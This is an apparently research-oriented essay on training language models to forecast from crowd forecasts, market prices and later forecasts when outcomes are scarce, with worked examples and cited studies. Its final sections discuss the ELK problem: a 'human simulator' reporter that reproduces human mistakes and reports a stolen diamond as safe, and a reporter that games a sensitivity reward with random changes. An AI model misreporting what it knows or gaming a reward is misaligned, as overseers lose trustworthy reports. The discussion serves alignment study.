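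Training a large language model on crowd medians is a problem if the model can learn the crowd's bias. A single word in the question predicts the gap between AI experts' dates for tasks and for occupations, so a model could easily learn that bias. Burns and colleagues warn that their large models may have lacked the right internal features for imitating a small model's mistakes, whereas future models will probably represent human behaviour very well. A language model has been trained on huge amounts of human opinion, so human errors may be much easier for it to copy than GPT-2's were for GPT-4.

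### Does the model already know how to forecast?

The explanation based on prior knowledge is more promising for forecasting. A language model may already have learned how often governments fall or rockets fail, and training on crowd forecasts might only teach it to express that knowledge as a sensible probability. The tuned prompts at Metaculus offer little support for this, because they helped the weakest model most. However, prompt tuning is only a rough guide to the effects of training.

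The OpenAI experiments also gave the student an unusually large advantage. GPT-4 was far more capable than its teacher, and people had already written about most of the skills it was learning to use. On short-range forecasting questions, the best AI systems and the best human forecasters are now about level, so there may be little gap to recover. On questions about 2040, nobody knows which forecasts better. Burns and colleagues caution that skills beyond human level may be harder to bring out, because the model would not have seen examples of them in its training text.

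Some of the methods that worked for weak teachers would also need changing. Encouraging confident predictions makes sense when every question has an answer that the student could know, but if an event has a true probability of 30%, pushing the model towards 0% or 100% makes its forecast worse. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a classifier that estimates whether the strong model already knows an answer. After training on one set of questions, the classifier also worked to some degree on other subjects, including mathematics. A developer building a version for forecasting would need many outcomes to find out on which kinds of question the model's probabilities are better than the crowd's.

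Burns and colleagues had correct answers throughout and checked their student models against them many times while developing their methods, although they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until later. A developer who has only crowd forecasts about 2040 can't choose between training methods this way. The developer could choose a method using questions that resolve within months, but it might not be the best one for long-range questions if the crowd's errors on those are different.

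Keeping training runs short is an easy way to limit how much the model memorises individual labels, but it protects much less against a bias the labels share. If a crowd's forecasts are five points too high on every question of a certain kind, the model can learn that pattern from relatively few examples, perhaps well before it starts to memorise the noise.

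## Can a later forecast serve as the label for an earlier date?

A crowd that is wrong in January may have corrected part of its error by June, because some of the events it had to guess about have happened by then. A developer can show the model only the evidence available in January and train it to match the crowd's June forecast, which serves as a later-forecast label. This label is available before the outcome and can teach the model to forecast better than the January crowd did.

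### What the crowd knows by June

Lee and colleagues' spaceflight model shows how this works. Suppose the interim news has a 50% chance of being good (π), and the chance of final success is 20% after bad news (α) and 80% after good news (β). The true probability in January is then

q = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 50%.

Lee and colleagues write m₀ for the crowd's January forecast, m₁ for its forecast after the interim news, and o for the outcome. If the crowd estimates α and β correctly, m₁ is either 80% or 20%. Neither is the right forecast for January, but they average 50% over many similar questions, and a model given only January's evidence learns that average.

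The same holds for any kind of news, as long as the June forecast is the right probability given the June evidence and that evidence includes everything known in January. If people in January could expect the June forecast to average 60%, they would already have good reason to forecast 60%.

The June forecast also varies less than the outcome. It is always 30 points from q, so its variance is 0.3² = 0.09, compared with 0.5² = 0.25 for the outcome, which is always 50 points from q. The difference of 0.16 is the uncertainty that remains in June (0.8 × 0.2), which adds noise to an outcome label but not to a June label.

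The January crowd had to guess π. If it guessed 70% instead of 50%, its forecast would be 62%. By June the news is out, so the mistake about π no longer affects the forecast, but mistakes about α and β still do. If the crowd also puts α and β five points too high, its January forecast is 67%, while its June forecast is 85% or 25%, depending on the news, and averages 55%. The table shows the expected squared error of each kind of label after averaging over similar questions, assuming the crowd's forecasts have no other noise.

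| Similar questions | January forecast | June forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0289 | 0.0925 | 0.2500 |
| 4 | 0.0289 | 0.0250 | 0.0625 |
| 20 | 0.0289 | 0.0070 | 0.0125 |
| 64 | 0.0289 | 0.0039 | 0.0039 |
| 500 | 0.0289 | 0.0027 | 0.0005 |

The June forecast is the best label when there are 4 to 63 questions. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations, where the intermediate price could be the best label if the crowd made large errors about π and the number of events was moderate. However, their simulated crowd always knew the interim result and took full account of it, which real crowds may not do. Lee and colleagues also didn't train a language model on such labels.

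### Prices that have nearly settled

For questions that are still open, Lee and colleagues suggest using a later price as the label if it has moved well away from the original price and is now close to 0 or 1. Such a price is nearly an outcome if similar prices have proved reliable in past data.

But choosing questions by their later price can bias the labels. Suppose a group of questions are all priced at 35% in January. By June, the price has risen to 95% on a quarter of them and fallen to 15% on the rest, which still averages 35%. If the developer keeps only questions priced above 90% or below 10% in June, every remaining label is 95%, and the model learns to answer 95% in January. This could easily happen with questions of the form "Will this happen by that date?", which can resolve Yes early but usually can't resolve No until the deadline. The developer can avoid the problem by keeping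 all the questions, whatever their June price.

Prices very close to resolution aren't always the most reliable either. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* examines 23 million trades on Kalshi sports contracts and reports that prices were almost perfectly calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but departed sharply from calibration as expiry approached.

### Training each prediction on the next

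AI researchers have trained earlier predictions on later ones since the 1950s. The general method is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, explains with a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. To train on outcomes, the forecaster waits until Saturday and then moves all of the week's forecasts towards 0% or 100%. Temporal-difference learning instead moves each forecast towards the next day's:

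new Monday forecast = old Monday forecast + a × (Tuesday forecast − old Monday forecast),

where a is a small step size. If the forecast was 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, and a is 0.1, the forecast for days like Monday rises to 52.5%. Only the last forecast before Saturday moves towards the actual weather. Over many weeks, the effect of the outcomes works its way back to Monday's forecasts through the days in between.

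Sutton uses a board game to show why training on a later prediction can work better than training on the outcome. Suppose a player reaches an unfamiliar position, then one that loses 90% of the time, and then wins by luck. Training on the outcome would raise the value of the unfamiliar position because a win followed it, but training on the next prediction would correctly give it a low value, since the later luck had nothing to do with that position.

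Sutton also ran a small experiment. A marker starts in the middle of a row of five squares and moves left or right at random until it leaves the row. For each square, the learner estimates the chance that the marker will leave on the right. Sutton made 100 training sets of ten such walks each and let the learner go through each set repeatedly until its estimates settled. Estimates trained purely on the next prediction had the smallest average error, and those trained on outcomes had the largest. When the learner saw each set only once, a mixture of the two methods did best, and training on outcomes alone still did worst.

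*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) shows that the size of the advantage depends on how often different starting points lead to the same intermediate situation. If they never do, there is no advantage. In the paper's example, a company tests 100 versions of a web page, all of which lead to the same checkout page. Few visitors to any one version buy anything, so its own sales give a noisy estimate of its purchase rate. But the company can use visitors from all 100 versions to estimate how often people at the checkout complete a purchase, then multiply that by the share of each version's visitors who get there. In a simulated process with 120 steps and five possible states at each step, temporal-difference learning cut the mean squared error to about a fifth.

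Different forecasting questions may have little in common halfway to resolution, especially if the model reads a long history specific to each one. This matters less when a crowd makes the June forecast, because people draw on knowledge from outside the training set.

The method becomes biased when the outcome also depends on how the intermediate situation came about. If one version of the web page attracts people who rarely complete a purchase, the pooled checkout rate will make that version look too good.

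Some developers already train models to forecast the same event from several dates, but they use the final outcome as the label for every date. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model this way to search for news and forecast 1,028 Polymarket events, with about four dates per event on average. On new events, the model's Brier score (the version for questions with several possible answers) fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Training on several dates worked better than training on one. The experiment didn't compare outcome labels with labels taken from later forecasts.

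### The model's own later answers

Lee and colleagues propose using the model's own June answer as the label for its January forecast when no market covers the question. Unlike the January answer, the June answer can teach the model something new because it can draw on five more months of news. This would also work for questions without strict resolution rules, such as whether Covid vaccines will effectively prevent Covid. They warn that an inaccurate model would produce noisy labels, and that a model can get the answer wrong even after the event if its search or fact-checking is poor.

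A model may also change its first answer too little as new evidence arrives. *Martingale Score* (2025) describes a test for this entrenchment that uses questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. An entrenched model's June answer would stay too close to its January answer, so using the June answer as the label would correct little of the January error.

If a developer trains a model on its own later answers about 2040, the training set also needs resolved questions or forecasts from an outside source. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 adjusted its evaluation of each position towards its evaluation of the next, but never adjusted the final position to match the result of the game. Samuel pointed out that a program that gives every position the same value would need no adjustment under this rule. He saw his program get worse during long periods of self-play, and Sutton thinks it may have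 been drifting towards such evaluations. A forecasting model that answers 50% to every question at every date would be just as consistent.

### Do forecasts move predictably?

The case for later-forecast labels assumes that nobody can predict which way the crowd will move. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a test of this that doesn't require knowing what evidence people saw. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the current forecast. If people update correctly, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. In the spaceflight example, a correct forecast moves from 50% to either 80% or 20%. The movement is 0.3² = 0.09, and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.16.

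A forecast's movement needn't match the fall in uncertainty on a single question. Someone forecasting whether two coin tosses will both be heads starts at 25%. If the tosses are heads and then tails, the forecast rises to 50% and then falls to zero, a movement of 0.3125, although uncertainty falls by only 0.1875. But the average movement over the four possible results is 0.1875.

Too much movement suggests that people overreact to news or forget earlier evidence, and too little suggests they update too slowly. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of forecasts.

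| Forecasts | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers forecasting world events | 1.20 |
| Betfair betting prices during sports matches | 1.046 |
| The same prices without very small trades | 1.012 |
| FanGraphs, an algorithm for baseball games | 0.931 |

The volunteers moved their forecasts 20% too much on average, and those who overreacted in the first half of the year tended to do so again in the second. A crowd median should be steadier, since changes that only a few people make have little effect on it. The betting prices passed the test almost perfectly, but they covered only the hours of a match, so they are weak evidence about how prices move between January and June.

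An average near 1 can also hide opposite errors at different times. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found too much movement far from resolution and too little close to it, in both sports betting and options on the S&P 500 share index. For the options, the change came about two weeks before expiry. In the paper's experiment, people treated very weak evidence as if it were about twice as strong as it was, and gave strong evidence too little weight. A label taken from a later forecast that is still far from resolution may therefore include overreactions to minor news. Averaging the forecast over a few weeks might remove some of them.

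### What bad updating does to the label

Slow updating does less harm to a later label than one might expect. Suppose the crowd makes only a fraction k of the move from its January forecast to the right June forecast. Then

average June forecast − q = (1 − k)(m₀ − q).

If the January forecast was 62%, q is 50% and k is one half, the June forecasts average 56%, so half of the original error remains. If the January forecast was right, slow updating adds no bias. The June forecasts would be 65% or 35% instead of 80% or 20%, which still average 50% and are less noisy. Later labels can also correct the error left by a crowd that had not fully reacted to old news by January, as long as the crowd catches up by June. How long this takes will vary, but *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) reports that prices may adjust only gradually even on Kalshi's basketball markets, where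 everyone can see the score.

Overreaction corresponds to a k above 1. It makes the labels noisier and, on average, wrong in the opposite direction from the January forecasts. With a k of 1.2, the June forecasts in this example would average 47.6%.

Forgetting is worse because it can bias the label even if the January crowd was right and the June crowd is well calibrated. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and one piece of evidence arrives in January and another, independent of it, in June. Each points the right way 70% of the time. If January's evidence is favourable, q is 70%. But the people answering in June use only the new evidence, and say 70% if it is favourable and 30% if it isn't. They are well calibrated, since events they put at 70% happen 70% of the time, and events they put at 30% happen 30% of the time. But after favourable January evidence, their forecasts average 53%, because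 June's evidence is then favourable 58% of the time. A model trained on these forecasts would learn to give January's evidence far too little weight. An ordinary calibration check would miss this kind of forgetting, but Augenblick and Rabin's test can detect it.

Their test is poor at detecting a wrong starting point. In simulations where people started at 60% instead of 50% but then updated correctly, it flagged a problem only 5% to 6% of the time, about as often as when nothing was wrong. Checking whether forecasts drifted up or down on average worked better, detecting the error 52% of the time with 100 sequences of forecasts, but those sequences usually continued until the answer was nearly certain. If the crowd is ten points too high in both January and June, its forecasts show no average drift between the two dates, and only outcomes can reveal the error.

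Political prices on Kalshi can have this problem, since Le found that they are often too close to 50%. Suppose a political event has a true probability of 10%, and later news makes it either 18% or 2%, with equal chance. By Le's estimates, the price more than a month before resolution would be about 22%. A day or two before resolution, it would be about 27% or 7%, which averages 17%. Using the later price as the label removes 5 points of the 12-point error, but a model trained on it still learns the other 7.

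### Next year's forecast of 2040

For a question decades away, waiting a year may correct very little of the forecast's error. Suppose that in December 2026 the crowd's forecast for a Mars landing by the end of 2040 is 14 points too high because it is slightly too optimistic about each of the next 14 years, adding one point of error per year. The December 2027 forecast would still be 13 points too high. A decisive event in 2027, such as a successful uncrewed landing, could make the new forecast much more informative, but the developer can't count on one.

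Sutton describes a way to train long-range forecasts on shorter-range ones. To forecast rain a week ahead, the learner also makes forecasts for every shorter period. It trains today's seven-day forecast on tomorrow's six-day forecast for the same date, and so on down to the one-day forecast, which it trains on the actual weather. A developer could do the same with years, training a model's ten-year forecast from 2026 on its nine-year forecast from 2027, and using outcomes only for the one-year forecasts. This would take one year of news instead of ten. But errors could build up. A bias of one point at each of the nine links between forecasts would add nine points to the ten-year forecast, and the outcomes of the one-year questions wouldn't reveal it.

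## How can proxies be combined with the outcomes that do arrive?

Any proxy can have a bias that can be detected only by comparing it with outcomes, but outcomes are noisy and, for long-range questions, mostly missing. A developer who has some of both can use the proxy to choose training examples, limit how far the model's forecasts move from the proxy, or give the proxy to the model as evidence. The developer can also reward the model for forecasting more accurately than the proxy, or use a few outcomes to correct many proxy forecasts before training on them.

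### Keeping only the forecasts that beat the crowd

In 2024, Halawi and colleagues generated 16 candidate forecasts for each training question and date by varying the news articles, the prompt and the language model. They kept a candidate only if it had a better Brier score than the crowd's forecast and was within 15 percentage points of it. They then averaged each remaining candidate with the crowd's forecast and used the average and the model's reasoning as the fine-tuning target.

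Suppose the crowd forecast is 60% and the event happens. Candidates between 60% and 75% pass the filter, and averaging them with the crowd forecast gives targets between 60% and 67.5%. If the event doesn't happen, the targets lie between 52.5% and 60%. The 15-point limit and the averaging guard against overconfidence. Without the limit, a candidate of 99% would pass whenever the event happened.

Of the 73,632 candidates, 13,253 passed, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent. Their full system combined three forecasts from this model with three from an ordinary GPT-4, and its Brier score on the test questions was 0.179. The system scored 0.186 without the fine-tuned model, and the crowd scored 0.149, so fine-tuning closed about a fifth of the gap to the crowd. A weighted average of the system's and the crowd's forecasts, with the crowd weighted four times as heavily,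 scored 0.146, slightly better than the crowd alone.

The filter is a weak way to correct a biased crowd. Suppose the candidates are spread evenly around the crowd's forecast c, and those that pass are a distance d from it on average. The target is c + d/2 when the event happens and c − d/2 when it doesn't, so the average target is

c + (d/2)(2q − 1),

where q is the true probability. The direction of the change depends on whether q is above 50%, when it should depend on whether q is above c. If the crowd says 60%, q is 55% and d is 8 points, the average target is 60.4%, slightly further from the truth than the crowd was. The filter works better if the model has evidence that puts most of its candidates on the right side of the crowd to begin with.

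### Penalising distance from the price

Lee and colleagues suggest training on outcomes while penalising the model for moving away from the market price. They would measure the distance with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and reduce the penalty for markets with few participants. They don't report a test of the idea, but the mathematics shows what it would do. With squared distances, the model minimises

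(p − y)² + λ(p − m)²,

where p is its forecast, y the outcome, m the price and λ the strength of the penalty. The best forecast is then (q + λm)/(1 + λ). If q is 30%, the price is 40% and λ is 1, the model learns to answer 35%.

Training with this penalty is equivalent to training on a blended label, (y + λm)/(1 + λ). *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) uses blended labels to train a model that forecasts how company takeovers will end. The weight on the market's probability is 0.3 when the companies announce the deal and falls to zero as the deal approaches resolution. The market's probability comes from seven days after the question date, so this part of the target is a later-forecast label.

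A weighted average of outcomes and proxies can be more accurate than either alone. In the earlier example, where events have a true probability of 30% and the crowd has five points of bias and ten of noise, the best weight on the proxy is the outcome's squared error divided by the sum of the two squared errors, provided the errors are independent.

| Similar questions | Error, average outcome | Error, average proxy | Error, best blend | Weight on proxy |
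|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2100 | 0.0125 | 0.0118 | 94% |
| 10 | 0.0210 | 0.0035 | 0.0030 | 86% |
| 80 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 | 0.0013 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0025 | 0.0002 | 8% |

With 80 similar resolved questions, outcomes and proxies are equally good, and an even blend of the two halves the error. But if the penalty's strength, λ, is fixed, part of the crowd's bias never goes away. With λ fixed at 1, the model would still be 2.5 points too high after a million questions, so λ should shrink as more similar questions resolve. Choosing the best λ also requires an estimate of the bias.

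The number of participants or the trading volume is only a rough guide to λ, because more traders may make a price less noisy without making it less biased.

### Giving the model the price

The developer can also put the price in the prompt and train the model only on outcomes. The model then learns to estimate the probability of the event given both the price and its other evidence. If the price is the best forecast, the model can learn to copy it. It can also learn to move political prices further from 50% if they are usually too close to it, and to adjust for news that has come out since the last trade. With enough outcomes, the model should be at least as accurate as the price, and training doesn't penalise it for departing from a price that is wrong.

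The difficulty is getting enough outcomes. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) sets up a test of this kind, in which a model sees part of a market's trading history and predicts the result. It has 84 markets for training and 18 for testing, far too few to detect a small improvement over the market price.

There is much more evidence about models that see the market price but haven't been trained to use it, and most of them would score better if they copied it. In August 2026, Dominus analysed 527 ForecastBench entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, and found that 442 scored significantly worse than the market. None scored significantly better after a correction for multiple tests, which is needed because a few of 527 entries would beat the market by luck. The superforecaster median and an entry from Cassi AI came closest, and both were significantly better without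 the correction. Dominus thinks those two results deserve some weight because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis.

Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price the forecasters were shown, but the 527 tests used a newer price. ForecastBench supplies a price from ten days before forecasts are due, while the tests used the price on the due date. Where both prices were available, the newer one was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084. The older price was easier to beat, but 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard still did no better than copying it.

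ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price. The median result, converted to a Brier score, improved from about 0.235 without the price to about 0.102 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored better, at about 0.085.

How a system organises its evidence seems to affect how well it uses the crowd's forecast. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested an agent that searches the web and, after each step, writes down a probability and a summary of the evidence for and against. On market questions, the agent's prompt includes the crowd's forecast. Across 200 past market questions, its Brier score was about 0.026, against 0.034 for the crowd's forecast alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and it came entirely from one of the two rounds of questions. The same language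 model with the same crowd forecasts and search tools, but without the running summary, scored about 0.045.

Murphy also evaluated an earlier Cassi AI entry with "crowdadj" in its name, presumably for "crowd-adjusted". According to Murphy, the system has the crowd's forecast in its prompt and uses search and other tools, but the paper doesn't explain the adjustment. The entry scored about 0.032 on the 200 market questions, close to the crowd's 0.034.

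*Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of presenting the market price, using 856 Kalshi contracts on whether a company would say a particular word in its next earnings call. GPT-5.1 made every forecast a week before the call.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model with news and the previous call's transcript | 0.1991 |
| The same, with the price added as plain text | 0.1674 |
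| The same, with instructions to start from the price and update it | 0.1470 |
| The price alone | 0.1402 |
| 70% price, 30% updated forecast | 0.1392 |

Telling the model to treat the price as a starting point improved its forecasts a lot, but they were still worse than the price. Only the mixture beat the price, by 0.001, which is roughly one standard error and could easily be luck. The model and the price were on opposite sides of 50% in 70 cases, and the price was right in 42 of them. The model did better when the market was unsure. It was right in 22 of the 38 cases with prices between 50 and 70 cents, but in only one of the 14 above 70.

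The published scores also show how far the model overreacted. If a mixture has weight w on the price, then

mixture's score = w × price's score + (1 − w) × model's score − w(1 − w)D,

where D is the average squared gap between the model and the price. The scores in the table imply a D of about 0.0145, or a typical gap of 12 points, and the best weight on the price is then about 73%. In other words, GPT-5.1 moved nearly four times as far from the price as its evidence justified. Training on outcomes with the price in the prompt could teach a model to make smaller moves.

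A model trained this way might depend on the price and do badly on questions that have no market. A developer could hide the price on a random half of the training questions, so that the model also learns to forecast without it.

### Rewarding an edge over the price

If a developer wants a model that beats the market, it seems natural to reward it for doing so. Measured in Brier scores, the model's edge over the price is

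(m − y)² − (p − y)².

But in reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same question, this reward gives the model the same update as the ordinary Brier score. The first term is the same for every attempt, so subtracting the group's average removes it.

Trading profit is a worse reward because it teaches the model only whether the probability is above or below the price, not what the probability is. Suppose the model buys one Yes contract when its forecast is above the price and one No contract when it is below. If the price is 30 cents and the true probability is 40%, forecasts of 31% and 99% lead to the same purchase and the same expected profit of 10 cents.

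Making the stake proportional to the gap between forecast and price doesn't help, because the expected profit, (p − m)(q − m), keeps rising until the forecast reaches 100%. The developer can fix this by charging a cost that grows with the square of the stake:

(p − m)(y − m) − ½(p − m)².

On average, this reward is highest when p equals q. It is exactly half of the Brier edge above, so a model trained on the repaired trading reward learns the same thing as one trained on the Brier score.

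*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used trading profit to evaluate a model, but not to train it. On 1,265 Polymarket questions, the model had a Brier score of 0.190, much worse than the market's 0.151. Yet simulated bets of one contract on every question made a profit of $52 on $433 staked, after costs of one cent per trade. Almost all the profit came from contracts priced between 40 and 60 cents, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied.

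A forecast can be profitable and still be less accurate than the market price. Suppose the true probability is 50%, the price is 45 cents and the model forecasts 80%. The model's error is 30 points and the market's is only 5, but the model buys Yes and gains 5 cents on average. Rewarding the model for profit would therefore reinforce the 80% forecast.

### What outcomes achieve alone

Adding a proxy is worthwhile only if it improves on training with outcomes alone, which is simpler and already works. Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on the outcomes of 10,000 Polymarket questions, which improved its score from 0.215 to 0.199. They reached 0.190 by adding 100,000 questions that a language model had generated, mostly from news, and combining seven forecasts for each question.

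The training method also affects how extreme the forecasts are. With the standard version of the training algorithm, which divides rewards by their spread within each group, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, only 7.9% were that extreme, although some of the model's reasoning turned into gibberish until the researchers added penalties for it.

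*Future-as-Label* tested its outcome-trained model on the Metaculus questions described earlier and on 500 automatically generated questions. On both sets it beat a model from the same family that had seven times as many parameters but lacked the outcome training. *Forecasting with RL*, Thinking Machines' guide to its training service, gives a recipe that uses 1,024 prediction-market questions and leaves the prices out of the prompt. The table shows Brier scores before and after training in these studies. Scores from different test sets aren't comparable, because some sets are harder than others.

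| Model | Test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3-32B | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| Qwen3-32B | 500 generated from news | 0.243 | 0.198 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 256 from prediction markets | 0.200 | 0.171 |
| GLM-5.3 | The same 256 | 0.205 | 0.153 |

The last two results are less certain than they look, because stopping training at a different point would have given a rather different score. GLM-5.3 improved to 0.175 after 16 training steps, worsened to 0.194 after 48 and finished at 0.153 after 128.

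Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, that the forecasting company Mantic trained on about 10,000 outcomes. Training raised its score on a Metaculus tournament from the second quarter of 2025 from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. On this logarithmic scale, forecasting 50% on every question scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The gain is equivalent to raising the probability on the correct answer from about 65% to 69%. Without Mantic's prepared research and forecasting tools, training added only 3 points.

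The training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, so they covered the test period and the months after it. Some of the improvement could come from learning what happened in 2025. However, the trained model made different mistakes from other leading models, and it supplied two of the five forecasts in the best combination Mantic found.

### Proxies and outcomes on the same questions

None of these studies trained otherwise identical models on prices and on outcomes for the same questions. Levy comes closest, but its price-trained and outcome-trained models had different training questions and sources of information, and dividing the rewards by their spread hurt the outcome-trained models more. Any of these differences could explain the better results with prices.

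*Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, a later essay by someone who also trained models on Polymarket prices for an Oxford thesis, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It reports that training on prices brought fast improvement on heavily traded questions but carried over poorly to other kinds. The essay suggests this happened because popular questions attract a lot of online commentary, so the model learns to find someone else's forecast instead of making its own. The writer switched to training on outcomes after building search tools that return only information from before the question date. The essay gives no figures for how poorly the price-trained models carried over, and the search tools changed at about the same time as the training labels.

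The data for a fair comparison already exist. The dataset behind Thinking Machines' recipe includes both market prices and outcomes, and its full training set has 3,587 questions. A developer could train one copy of a model on the prices, one on the outcomes, one on a blend of the two, and one on the outcomes with the price in the prompt. The developer could then compare the four models' forecasts on the same later questions, including some with no market.

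### Correcting many proxies with a few outcomes

So far, each outcome has affected only the training example it belongs to. A developer can also use outcomes to estimate the crowd's bias and then correct the labels on questions that haven't resolved.

Suppose there are 1,000 similar questions, and the crowd says 15% on half of them and 55% on the other half. The developer picks 100 at random and waits for the outcomes. The crowd's forecasts for these 100 average 35%, but only 30 of the events happen. The crowd therefore seems to be five points too high on average, so the developer subtracts five points from the labels on the other 900 questions, which become 10% and 50%.

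This is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It estimates the overall frequency of the events as

average proxy on all questions + average of (outcome − proxy) on resolved questions.

The estimate is right on average however biased the proxy is, as long as the resolved questions are a random sample of the whole set. A developer can apply the same idea directly to training by minimising

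average of (p − m)² on all questions + average of [(p − y)² − (p − m)²] on resolved questions.

The first part trains the model on the proxies, and the second part cancels their bias. On average, the total equals the Brier score the developer would have measured if every question had resolved.

However, the correction is noisy because it is estimated from outcomes. If the true probabilities in the example are 10% and 50%, the average of q(1 − q) is 0.17. With 100 outcomes, the estimated bias has a standard error of √(0.17/100), or about 4 points, which is nearly as large as the five-point bias. Correcting the labels reduces their expected squared error only if 0.17/n is less than 0.05², where n is the number of outcomes, so the developer needs at least 69 outcomes. With fewer, the developer would do better to leave the bias alone or correct only part of it.

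Applying the same correction to every question also assumes that the bias is the same at every probability. A developer who estimates separate corrections for low and high forecasts will need more outcomes.

### When the resolved questions are different

The questions that resolve early are not a random sample. Suppose the 1,000 questions ask whether various events will happen by the end of 2040. The crowd's average forecast is 35%, and the true average is 30%. By 2030, 60 of the events have happened and 20 have become impossible, so 75% of the 80 resolved questions have resolved Yes. If the crowd also averaged 35% on those 80, the correction adds 40 points, which raises the average label on the remaining questions to 75%. The correction has replaced labels that were about five points too high with labels that are more than 45 points too high.

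The developer can avoid this error by using only questions whose deadlines have passed, regardless of when they resolved. But in 2030, all of those questions will have had much shorter horizons than the ones about 2040. If the crowd is five points too high on one-year questions and ten points too low on questions about 2040, applying the one-year correction of subtracting five points will leave the labels for 2040 15 points too low.

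Weighting can help when the resolved and unresolved questions differ in ways that the developer can see. Suppose 90 of 100 resolved questions are about sport, where the crowd has no bias, and ten are about politics, where its forecasts average ten points too high. The average bias is one point. If the unresolved questions are half sport and half politics, their average bias is five points, which the developer can estimate by giving each subject equal weight. But the estimate for politics depends on only ten outcomes, with a standard error of up to 16 points. And weighting can't correct for a kind of question that hasn't resolved at all, such as questions about events that could happen at any time until the end of 2040 but never do.

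The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed the surrogate index in 2019 to estimate the long-term effects of policies from intermediate results, years before the final outcomes arrive. In a test on a Californian job-training programme, the index closely estimated the programme's effect over nine years from participants' employment in the first six quarters.

To adapt the index to forecasting, a developer would take old questions that have both intermediate results and final outcomes, and fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the intermediate results. The formula could also use the crowd's later forecasts. Suppose 40% of past space projects that passed an uncrewed test went on to carry people by their deadline, compared with 5% of the rest. If an uncrewed ship lands safely on Mars in 2029, the label for a crewed landing by 2040 would be 40%, even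 if the crowd said 60%.

The method relies on two assumptions. The first is that the intermediate results capture everything about the starting point that affects the final outcome. If two projects both pass the test but only one has funding for a crewed flight, they shouldn't get the same label. The second is that the relationship between the test and the outcome is the same now as it was for the older projects, which may not be true if engineering has become much faster. Developers can partly check the second assumption, for example by fitting the formula to projects from the 1960s and 1970s and seeing how well it predicts the results of later ones.

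## Does the model learn about the event or about the people who forecast it?

A developer can correct a crowd's errors only where outcomes reveal them. Elsewhere, a model can match its proxy labels either by estimating the probability of the event, which works when the crowd is right, or by predicting what the crowd will say, including its mistakes.

Predicting the event gives the same answers as predicting the crowd unless the crowd is wrong. Predicting the crowd then gets the better training score, as in the earlier example of a crowd with a five-point bias.

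A model trained on crowd forecasts may score better because it has learned more about the events or because it has learned to predict what the crowd will say. The developer can't tell which from the score alone, and the labels don't identify the questions the crowd got wrong. The difference matters when someone asks about an event on which the model has better evidence than people do.

### The human simulator

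*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar problem with security cameras. A developer trains a model to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and uses it to find actions that keep a diamond safe. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. The model would predict that footage, even though its internal calculations may include the theft.

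To extract that information, the developer trains another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond safe?" People supply the training answers for simple cases that they can judge correctly. Two different kinds of reporter would get all of these cases right. A *direct translator* reads the answer from the model's internal calculations, while a *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the footage would say. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the cameras to hide the theft, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

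In forecasting, the footage corresponds to the news and data that the crowd has seen. People's training answers about the diamond are all correct, so the direct translator and the human simulator get the same training score. But crowd forecasts contain mistakes, and the human simulator scores better on them because it reproduces those mistakes.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a possible fix and how it could fail. A human simulator ignores much of the model's internal state, so the developer could reward reporters whose answers are more sensitive to that state. But a reporter could use the state only as a source of random numbers for picking among the situations that a person would think consistent with the footage. Its answers would vary more without revealing anything else about the diamond. A forecasting version would reward a model for changing its forecast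 after reading documents that the crowd hadn't seen. A model could earn that reward by moving its forecast up or down at random, and the developer could tell that the changes were useless only by checking outcomes.

### Recording forecasts as things people said

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system called Scientist AI that would separate claims from facts before training begins. Its training data would present something as a fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else would become a *communication act*, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For instance, the data would state that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards.

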